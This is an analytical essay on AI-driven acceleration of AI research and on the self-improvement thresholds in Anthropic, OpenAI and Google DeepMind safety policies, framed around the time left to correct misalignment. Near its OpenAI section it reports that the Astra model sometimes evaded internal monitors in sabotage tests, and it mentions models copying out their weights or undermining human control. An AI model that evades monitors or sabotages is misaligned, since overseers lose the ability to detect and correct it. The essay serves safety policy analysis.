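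The Index is more useful to Anthropic for the replacement test, since the share would have to approach 100% before Claude could replace its research staff. It may also give some indication of how long the correction cycle takes. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its work, to the point where no group of people could easily understand or control them. When people lead fewer projects, they may take longer to find out why a model has misbehaved. If so, a rising Index could mean less time for correction even at the same pace of progress.

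### A delay and a waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei announced measures that went beyond the safeguards in the policy. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said no incident had triggered the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company also moved more than 100 specialists to security work and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026).

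Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where companies are months apart, but it is little time for correcting misalignment. In the example with a twofold speed-up, a six-week delay would lengthen a 12-month window to about 13.4 months, and only if all other capabilities work stopped too. A correction cycle at that pace takes 4.5 months even if half of it speeds up along with capabilities. The possibility that the delay could be extended matters more than the six weeks, because it makes the length of the delay depend on the state of the safety work, as the old pledge did, though Anthropic alone decides whether that work is good enough.

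The other measure is a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model for research on future models, except for safety work. This addresses the loss of time to correct misalignment more directly than anything in the table of planned safeguards. It delays capabilities research while giving alignment researchers immediate access to the best model, and it leaves time to study that model before using it to help build another.

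The waiting period slows progress more when new models arrive more often. METR described three internal models that finished training between July and October. If Anthropic produces one every six weeks, a 14-day wait leaves capabilities researchers with an older model for a third of the time. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which at that rate would always keep these researchers at least one model behind. A qualified agency could extend the wait, which would give an outside body a power to slow development that the reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports lack. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the plan depends on trusting that agency, and that rules aimed only at frontier companies would let those companies write them and shut out competitors.

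## METR's measurement of acceleration at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, METR published its own estimate of the company's acceleration. It concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3x or 3x.

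The time left to correct misalignment varies considerably across that range. If 24 months of progress remain at the baseline rate, a speed-up of 1.3 leaves about 18 months and a speed-up of 3 leaves 8. If half of each correction cycle speeds up along with capabilities, about 3.5 cycles fit in the 18 months and 2 in the 8 months.

### Access and method

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, at the company's invitation. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although the companies it evaluates let it use their models.

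METR's list of what it examined, reproduced by thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. METR also saw headcounts, internal surveys and figures on how much code different teams produced. It interviewed about 15 key staff, but the most sensitive topics were off limits. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide data. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring acceleration collected data and did analysis for METR, and commented on its work.

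The main evidence that METR could publish is its estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so 12 months of progress at the new rate equals between 18 and about 34 months at the earlier rate. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is wider, presumably because the confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that the index measures capability poorly.

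METR's result depends heavily on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models the company had not yet launched. In the 24-month example, someone who relied on Anthropic's figure would overestimate the developers' time by about six weeks.

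As thezvi points out, a single large jump doesn't explain Anthropic's results once the internal models are included, because they continue the faster climb. The released models alone would also fit one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and the old pace otherwise. Anthropic's frontier rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months' progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a later, less capable model, scored only about one point above the trend.

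A single five-month jump would cut a 24-month window for correcting misalignment to 19 months, while a lasting doubling of the rate of progress would cut it to 12. The evidence for a lasting doubling comes from a few models that hardly anyone outside Anthropic can test.

Staff estimates also suggest acceleration but add little evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Cotra roughly estimates that a tenfold increase in research labour doubles the pace of progress. By that estimate, a twelvefold gain across the whole company would be about enough to explain METR's result.

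This agreement could easily be a coincidence. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. It had been just as critical of a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. In its May review of that report, METR objected to the survey's sample size, question wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

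### The withheld evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted a version of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

METR acknowledges in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together. METR's team also disagreed, so the estimate of about double is the view of most of the people who worked on the project.

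McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat published, he defended them by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason follows from the argument from lost time, since publishing a method for acceleration could shorten the correction window at every company that used it. This is a good reason to hide methods, but a weaker reason to hide the size of a speed-up, which gives rivals much less to copy. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

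thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. That may be right, but METR described the evidence as informative, which is different from saying that all of it pointed towards a large speed-up. A better reason to trust the result is that METR did not set out expecting it. The team thought a substantial acceleration would be surprising, because progress depends on growth in compute and research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

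The redactions also make it hard for outsiders to follow changes over time. In its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR compared the public version with the private one and other internal data. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anyone who planned safety work around the public version would have expected more time to correct misalignment than Anthropic's own data supported.

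### Well-specified tasks

METR limits its finding to well-specified tasks because AECI mostly covers work that a program or an examiner can check. Developers can train models on such tasks more easily than on work that calls for judgement, so the index may overstate how quickly models are improving in general. METR says it is even less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer tasks. However, it found that growth in AECI had sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects, so the index could err in either direction.

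This restriction weakens the claim that AI in general is improving twice as fast. It does less to weaken the argument that faster progress leaves less time to correct misalignment, because some abilities that would make a system hard to correct, such as breaking into computers, are easy to check. Much of the work of correcting misalignment, such as deciding whether a model's good behaviour is sincere, has no clear pass-or-fail test. If models are improving twice as fast on checkable tasks and more slowly on everything else, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner without AI becoming equally useful for correcting misalignment.

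Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, raises a different question about the phrase, which is who specifies the tasks. Writing in a personal capacity in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he suspects that it is very often human researchers working towards goals set by managers. To him this looks like people using AI as a tool, which he finds much less alarming than AI planning and building its own successor.

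METR's phrase refers to the tasks on which it measured the models, not the assignments Anthropic's researchers give them. METR does largely agree with Ball that people still direct the research, but it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. These limits on AI's role don't restore any of the time lost for correcting misalignment.

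### Computing power as a rival explanation

Ball also relays objections from sceptics including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. They pointed to the lack of published data and to Anthropic's spending on compute, which seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. On this view, the spending alone may explain Anthropic's progress.

METR, which had Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may still be growing quickly, but steady growth can't explain why progress sped up. If compute tripled every year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would contribute the same amount to progress in both periods.

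Ball replies that training is only one use of compute. Anthropic also runs its models to write software, design experiments, generate training data and analyse results, and every leading developer has greatly increased its compute for this kind of work since METR's baseline period. METR's public statement about training compute does not address this point. METR had data on Anthropic's spending on AI agents, which would help to settle the question.

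However, Ball's explanation is mostly compatible with METR's, because a speed-up from spending more compute on running AI researchers is still a speed-up from AI. It does change the forecast. A company can get more AI research by running more copies of a model or by building a better one, but each extra copy costs money to run. Suppose Cotra's tenfold factor still applied to the next doubling of progress. If the models did not improve, Anthropic would have to run roughly ten times as many AI researchers, which could take years of building data centres. If better models supplied most of the extra labour, the doubling could come much sooner.

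Ball concludes that the feedback is real but limited by how much capital companies can raise. He still thinks it could increase capabilities faster over the next year or so than ever before. He therefore disagrees with more alarmed readers mainly about whether AI will take over its own development and whether governments should ban its use in research. He gives little reason to think that developers have as much time as they used to.

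### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI, according to Infobae, although it considers this number very uncertain too. More cautiously, it says that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

At double the old pace, Anthropic would make one extra month of baseline progress per month and cover a 24-month distance in 12 months. If AI supplies 80% of that extra progress, the pace without it would be 1.2 times the old one, and the distance would take 20 months. If AI supplies only half, the pace without it would be 1.5 times the old one, and the distance would take 16 months. Taking AI out of capabilities research would thus recover between four and eight of the 12 months lost. This calculation assumes that the effects of the different causes add up, which may not be true of real research.

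METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress sped up in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. This is broadly consistent with what Anthropic said when it introduced Mythos Preview. The company had interviewed the people responsible for the advances behind the model and was confident that they had made them without significant help from AI, though it kept the details secret. Human discoveries may have given Anthropic a one-time boost, with AI keeping the pace high after the boost had passed.

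Before METR's study, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gave several possible explanations for the jump in Anthropic's scores. The company had been behind on Epoch's index and might simply have caught up. It might have made an unusually large increase in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times larger. Models might have learned general skills that help on many agentic benchmarks (tests of whether a model can carry out long tasks by itself) at once. Or AI might have made researchers so productive that progress had tripled, though Todd doubted this.

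METR's finding on training compute suggests that Todd's second explanation doesn't account for the whole year, and the internal models make a single jump less plausible. The other two alternatives to AI as the cause remain partly open. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. Given its warning about checkable tasks, models may also have improved more at what benchmarks measure than at anything else.

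### What attribution changes

Faster AI progress leaves less time to correct misalignment, whatever the cause, but Anthropic's threshold is met only if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. A company that spent months working out the cause before acting would have less time left to make corrections.

Once a company has started to respond, knowing the cause of the acceleration becomes useful, because the cause affects how the pace is likely to change and which safeguards would slow it.

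| Main cause of the faster pace | What is likely to happen next | What would give more time |
|---|---|---|
| AI doing or assisting research | Further acceleration is possible, because better models can do better research | Keeping new models out of capabilities research |
| Faster growth in training compute | The faster pace lasts as long as money, chips and electricity keep up | Limiting or delaying large training runs |
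| A one-time jump in training compute | Later gains arrive early, then progress slows | Delaying the jump; limits imposed afterwards help less |
| Discoveries by human researchers | The pace may fall back once developers have used the discoveries | Limiting capability gains from any source |

METR believes AI causes most of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period targets the main cause. If the main cause were training compute, the waiting period would slow progress very little, and the company's delay to its next pretraining run would be more useful.

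Keeping AI out of all research would be a mistake even if AI caused the whole speed-up. Ball points out that every leading developer relies on AI for safety work, including monitoring agents and studying how models work internally. Without that help, each correction cycle would take longer, which might cancel much of the benefit of having more time to correct misalignment. Anthropic's exemption for safety work avoids this problem, but Ball notes that some alignment research also improves capabilities, so the exemption could allow some of the acceleration that the waiting period is meant to prevent.

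### Epoch's index shows no further doubling

Epoch's Capabilities Index seems to conflict with METR's result. The best score on it rose by about 14 to 16 points a year from late 2024 to September 2026, and that rate did not double again. If a leading company has been improving twice as fast since October 2025, one might expect faster growth in the best score.

Both findings could be right, because METR followed one company, while the best score on Epoch's index belongs to whichever developer is ahead. As a hypothetical example, suppose the leader gains 15 points a year, and Anthropic, starting 7.5 points behind, begins to gain 30 points a year. Anthropic would take six months to catch up, and during that time the best score would keep rising at the old rate. Todd's observation that Anthropic had been lagging makes this explanation more plausible.

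Epoch's trend also relies on models that outsiders can test. The three recent internal models that METR examined were unreleased when METR reported, so they could not have affected the public trend up to September. Anthropic also uses its own version of the index, which may weight abilities differently from Epoch's.

These explanations can reconcile METR's result with Epoch's index only temporarily. If Anthropic really is gaining points twice as fast as before, the best score should rise faster once the company has caught up and released its internal models. If Epoch's index keeps rising at its old rate well into 2027 despite those releases, either METR's estimate will look too high or the acceleration will have been one company catching up. A deliberate slowdown or a decision to keep models private would make this test harder to interpret.

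Until then, Epoch's index gives a better idea of how quickly the most capable public models are improving across the industry. METR's figure is more relevant to misalignment inside a company, because an internal model can write code, run experiments and cause harm before the public knows it exists. But METR's study covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether competitors have sped up by a similar amount.

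### The baseline

METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI progress may already have been unusually fast. Epoch AI attributed an acceleration to reasoning models, the first widely known of which, OpenAI's o1, appeared in September 2024. About two thirds of METR's baseline period therefore came after the start of that acceleration. Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting different curves, such as a straight line and one that steepens over time, to the history of four capability measures and checking which best predicted results left out of the fit.

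As with the baseline in Anthropic's own threshold, a speed-up measured from a period that was already fast understates how much time developers have lost. If new kinds of model had already raised the pace by a third since 2023, and the pace then doubled, progress that would have taken 24 months at the 2023 pace would take nine. Halving the 24 months would wrongly give 12, because the doubling is measured from the later, faster pace.

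Correcting for this by multiplying METR's 1.9 by whatever acceleration Epoch found from reasoning models would give a meaningless result. The two organisations used different measures, METR studied one company while Epoch studied the wider field, and the periods overlap, so some of the same progress could be counted twice. A sound estimate would track one company on one index from before reasoning models to the present. Anthropic may have the data for this, since METR mentions an unreleased model from 2022 in its study.

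METR has the opposite concern about its baseline. If Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow for reasons specific to the company, its speed-up looks larger than it would against a more typical period. This is consistent with Epoch's result, because the industry as a whole could have progressed quickly in those years while Anthropic progressed slowly. The net error in the 1.9 figure is therefore unclear.

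Estimates of how much time remains can avoid the baseline problem by measuring both distance and pace in index points. If safe correction stops being possible 30 points above today's models and capabilities rise by 15 points a year, two years remain, however fast progress was in 2023. At 30 points a year, one year remains. The distance is the harder of the two to estimate, because nobody knows at what score a model would become too capable to correct safely.

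## OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, sets its highest threshold for AI research at a fivefold speed-up, compared with Anthropic's twofold. But OpenAI promises a stronger response, which is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be in force, although OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

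### The High and Critical levels

The policy covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines self-improvement as the ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable, and sets two levels for this ability.

| Level | What the model can do | Risk OpenAI describes | Required response |
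|---|---|---|---|
| High | Help as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Self-improvement may be starting to accelerate | Security controls |
| Critical | Fully automate AI research and development | New capabilities and risks could emerge too fast for OpenAI's oversight | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

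A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by meeting either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The model must do so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of a generation that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

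OpenAI treats both indicators as signs of fully automated research, but a company could become five times faster while people still did part of the work. The lagging indicator also requires the model to cause the speed-up, so it excludes speed-ups that come from new chips alone, as Davidson's threshold does.

### Security controls, then a halt

OpenAI's reason for the Critical level is close to the argument from lost time. It worries that risks could emerge so quickly that its "current oversight practices are insufficient to identify and mitigate new risks", including risks to human control of the AI. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Faster research does no immediate harm, so OpenAI justifies tracking self-improvement by calling the risk "potentially irremediable". This fits the idea that misalignment can be corrected only for a limited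 time.

At the High level, OpenAI's concern is having enough time to prepare for the Critical level, which will require large investments in safety research, operations and security. OpenAI says it must have made significant progress on these by the time a model reaches High. Yet the only safeguard it requires at High is security controls, which mainly protect the model from theft and give researchers no extra time to correct it. At this level, the policy doesn't require a minimum amount of alignment research or limit how fast capabilities may advance.

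OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of models rated High for cybersecurity, but not of those rated High for self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, tentatively favoured applying the same rule to self-improvement. This difference may matter little in practice, since a model that works as well as a research engineer is probably also good at hacking. By August 2026, OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other models High for cybersecurity.

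A halt at the Critical level would extend the time left to correct misalignment by however long it lasted. But when OpenAI published the policy, it had not worked out what safeguards would meet a Critical standard, so nobody could estimate how long a halt would last.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent because OpenAI attached the same halt to its Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its new model, Astra. It confirmed that Astra had reached the level in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, and began releasing the model two days later. In the 27 days between 7 August and the release, OpenAI paused some work and strengthened its isolation and monitoring. Engineers can build protections like these in weeks, but finding out why a model has an unintended goal and checking a fix could take much longer. A halt of similar length for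 self-improvement might end before researchers could complete even one such correction.

The halt would also have to cover enough of the company's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses AI in its own research, reports that computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work it analysed within a week of OpenAI restricting Astra to more secure environments. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" without specifying whether that means one model or all capabilities research. If it means one model, researchers could keep using most of their computing power on other models, and the company would gain less time than the word "halt" suggests.

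### Thirty months of progress before the alarm

In May 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argued that the threshold comes too late, that nobody can measure it and that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has reached it.

The argument about lateness assumes that "several months" means six, and that progress jumps straight from the baseline pace to five times that pace. OpenAI would then make 6 × 5 = 30 months of baseline progress before its lagging indicator confirmed the speed-up. The post calls this roughly three years, although it is two and a half. In the earlier 24-month example, the window would close after 4.8 months, more than a month before OpenAI reached its threshold.

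Because OpenAI does not define "several", it could also choose a shorter period. The table applies three possible readings to the same example.

| Months at five times the pace | Baseline progress made | Baseline progress left, out of 24 months | Calendar time left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 months | 9 months | 1.8 months |
| 4 | 20 months | 4 months | 0.8 months |
| 6 | 30 months | None | None |

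Even the shortest of these leaves less than two months for correction, unless the halt begins at once and covers all capabilities work.

The post acknowledges that assuming a sudden jump is generous, because with a gradual acceleration more progress would occur before the count of months began. Suppose the pace climbs evenly from the baseline to five times the baseline over a year. OpenAI would make 36 months of baseline progress during the climb, then another 15 to 30 while it waited three to six months for confirmation. The pace would reach Anthropic's threshold of a doubling after three months, following only 4.5 months of baseline progress. Anthropic would also need time to confirm the doubling, and the two companies use different baselines, but the difference is still very large.

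The post is too quick to dismiss OpenAI's other ways of acting early. It sets aside the leading indicator, an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, on the grounds that this warning would come too late. That is probably right if AI accelerates research gradually, since models could speed up the work considerably without being superhuman at it. But after a sudden jump in ability, OpenAI could identify a superhuman researcher before the model had worked for several months. OpenAI also says it will start work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, and it requires extra safeguards during development for models it forecasts will become Critical. These provisions could save a lot of time, but they depend on OpenAI's forecasts and its willingness to act on them.

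### Measurement and judgement

OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. If it released small updates every few weeks, for example, people could disagree about when the updates added up to a new generation. The post also points out that Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress in pretraining has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. Much recent progress has come from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely.

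The post goes too far in suggesting that a fivefold speed-up might already lie within the measurement error. A threefold range could more easily obscure a doubling. METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, was wide but did not include 5, so evaluators with access to a company's data could probably recognise a fivefold speed-up if they agreed on what to measure. OpenAI's high threshold would be easier to confirm than Anthropic's, but much more of the time available to correct misalignment would have passed by then.

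OpenAI has since suggested a common measure of progress called perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to use it alongside other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site that cites TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Because o1 and o3 are reasoning models, perplexity might miss much of the improvement that OpenAI uses as its example of a generation. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

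For now, OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside evaluators test a model only if OpenAI thinks the deployment warrants it. According to the LessWrong post, the system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber abilities but none for self-improvement. Anthropic also judges its own models, but the public can at least compare its judgements with the estimate in METR's study.

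In September 2026, OpenAI called for international technical standards, including shared measures of progress towards self-improvement and oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI did not intend them as a system for licensing or approving models. Unless governments wrote the standards into law, a company could still decide whether to continue.

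### The clause on rivals

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. Fortune (2025) reported that this could apply even to a model with critical risk. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim.

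The LessWrong post calls this clause an escape hatch. The April 2025 commentary was more favourable, arguing that a public admission is better than a quiet retreat and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. But its author did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals.

The clause makes more sense for weapons than for misalignment. If a rival's model already helps anyone build a biological weapon, a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm. But a rival's misaligned model does not make OpenAI's model safer, and a second misaligned model adds to the danger, so OpenAI should find it hard to show that skipping its own corrections would not increase the overall risk. However, OpenAI makes that assessment itself, and it lists the halt among the safeguards that the clause would let it adjust. If the rival had not stopped at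 all, even a very short halt by OpenAI could count as more protective.

OpenAI has not replied in the comments on the LessWrong post, but some of its later proposals, such as the shared measures of progress, address the same weaknesses.

### The automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Whether the system reaches the High level depends on how much it helps, not on whether "intern" sounds more junior than the mid-career engineer in that level.

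According to OpenAI, by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The High level refers to an assistant for every researcher, so this uneven use makes it harder to tell whether OpenAI has reached that level.

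Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described the 3.1 workdays as research output, but OpenAI was counting effort. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully interprets the figure as the amount of work people hand to agents, not the number of researchers agents could replace.

Over the six months before OpenAI's announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A mid-career engineer might also need a question answered during a day's work, so this doesn't rule out the High level, but it suggests that many of the agents' hours still required some of a researcher's time.

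On the generous assumption that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a researcher's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour as its staff provide alone, well short of the tenfold increase that Cotra thinks would double the pace of progress. A fivefold speed-up would require software to advance nine times as fast (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5), if software supplies half of AI progress, as Davidson guessed, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. In Cotra's simple model, that would take 81 times as much labour, and more as discoveries got harder. This stretches a rough model a long way, but it suggests that OpenAI's threshold is much further off than Anthropic's.

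OpenAI warns that its overall pace will probably not rise as fast as these measures of activity, and that its computing power has also grown. Its account gives no estimate of the speed-up factor, on which the lagging indicator depends. Outsiders can see that OpenAI's researchers use agents much more than they did in January, but not how much faster its models are improving.

OpenAI apparently doesn't believe that it has reached the Critical level. "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today," it wrote in September, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. This leaves open whether any of its models has reached High. The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of the launch, starting with Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity, but the list doesn't include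 the model's level for self-improvement.

### An unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise its policy, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It wanted to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Most of the existing policy dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In version 2 of the policy, OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached a Critical level, but Astra reached one before the update.

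No new version seems to have appeared by 4 December 2026, so the fivefold threshold apparently still stands, but OpenAI has published parts of a new approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework for this. *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and organises safeguards by whether the company is using a model in research, internally or in public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

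These checks could give researchers more time at any speed of progress, if OpenAI holds a model back when the evidence is weak. They would apply long before a fivefold speed-up.

Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November would go further and require companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They want the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. A measure of speed would miss time lost to poor monitoring, because developers can't begin to correct misbehavior they can't see, however slowly capabilities advance. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. But OpenAI also judged Astra better aligned overall,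 and the evidence of evasion came largely from tests that told the model to evade. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

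## Google DeepMind's acceleration and automation levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) has two thresholds for AI research, one for faster progress and one for full automation. Neither includes a speed-up factor. The framework also has a lower threshold for models that might be able to evade human oversight.

### The two research levels

Google bases its policy on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that researches how to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost as the team.

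Google can confirm that a model has reached the acceleration level only after progress has sped up. The automation level depends on what a model can do, so tests could reveal it before Google uses the model.

Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year and OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up, but Google doesn't define "substantially". It also doesn't specify which years count as historical or how long the faster pace must last. A 1.5-fold or a threefold speed-up could count as substantial, though the threefold one leaves half as much time to correct misalignment.

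One advantage of leaving out the number is that Google can't treat a speed-up of 1.97 as safely below the threshold and is free to act at 1.5. But outsiders can't show that Google has crossed the threshold, even with good data. METR's estimate for Anthropic was useful partly because readers could compare it with a published figure.

The automation level is more specific, though "any team" is ambiguous. The phrase most naturally means that the model could replace whichever team Google chose, but it could also mean that replacing one team is enough, which would happen much sooner. The cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's, which allows AI to cost up to five times as much as the staff it replaces. An AI system that could do a team's work in a fifth of the time at three times the cost might not meet Google's automation level, but a company racing its competitors might still pay for it.

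Google has had thresholds for AI research since the first version of its framework in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The definitions of the two current levels are the same as in version 3.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

### A broader reason than lost time

Google DeepMind worries that models with these research abilities could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". It calls the abilities a cross-cutting risk factor because this could contribute to severe harm in several ways, including misalignment and misuse.

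Having less time to correct misalignment would make society less able to manage AI, and governments and outside researchers would also have less time to respond. But society could also become worse at managing AI without losing any time, for example if thieves spread a powerful model or if people stopped understanding the research that AI does for them. Google's reason is compatible with the argument from lost time but doesn't depend on it.

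In version 3.0, Google DeepMind described the risks in more detail. A model that can accelerate AI research may also be better at undermining human control. Its usefulness may tempt companies to deploy it more widely, at greater risk. Outsiders who misused it might build or spread other powerful models unsafely. The accompanying post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), described AI research accelerating to "potentially destabilizing levels". It linked misalignment to the likelihood that companies would build such models into their own development process. This concern is more about sabotage than about the time left to correct misalignment.

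Google's explanation of its security recommendations does consider time, but only in terms of how fast a thief could move. It says that someone who obtained a model at the automation level, and had enough computing power, could quickly reach much more powerful capabilities, and that defenders might have no effective response. It also says that the theft of a model at the acceleration level could affect society's ability to adapt to powerful AI. But a model at either level would speed up Google's own research first, leaving researchers less time to correct Google's models even if nobody stole anything.

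### Safeguards and further development

Google recommends a security level for each threshold, using a framework for protecting model weights developed by RAND, a US research organisation. For the acceleration threshold, it recommends security level 3, which may include measures that prevent anyone from gaining access to the weights on their own. For the automation threshold, it recommends security level 4, which may also include isolating the weights and strengthening data centre security. These measures make the weights harder to steal, including for a model that tries to copy itself out of the company.

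Google DeepMind says it doesn't recommend even stronger security at the acceleration level because it expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. This is plausible, but it also means that much of the acceleration would stay inside Google, where security against theft doesn't affect the pace.

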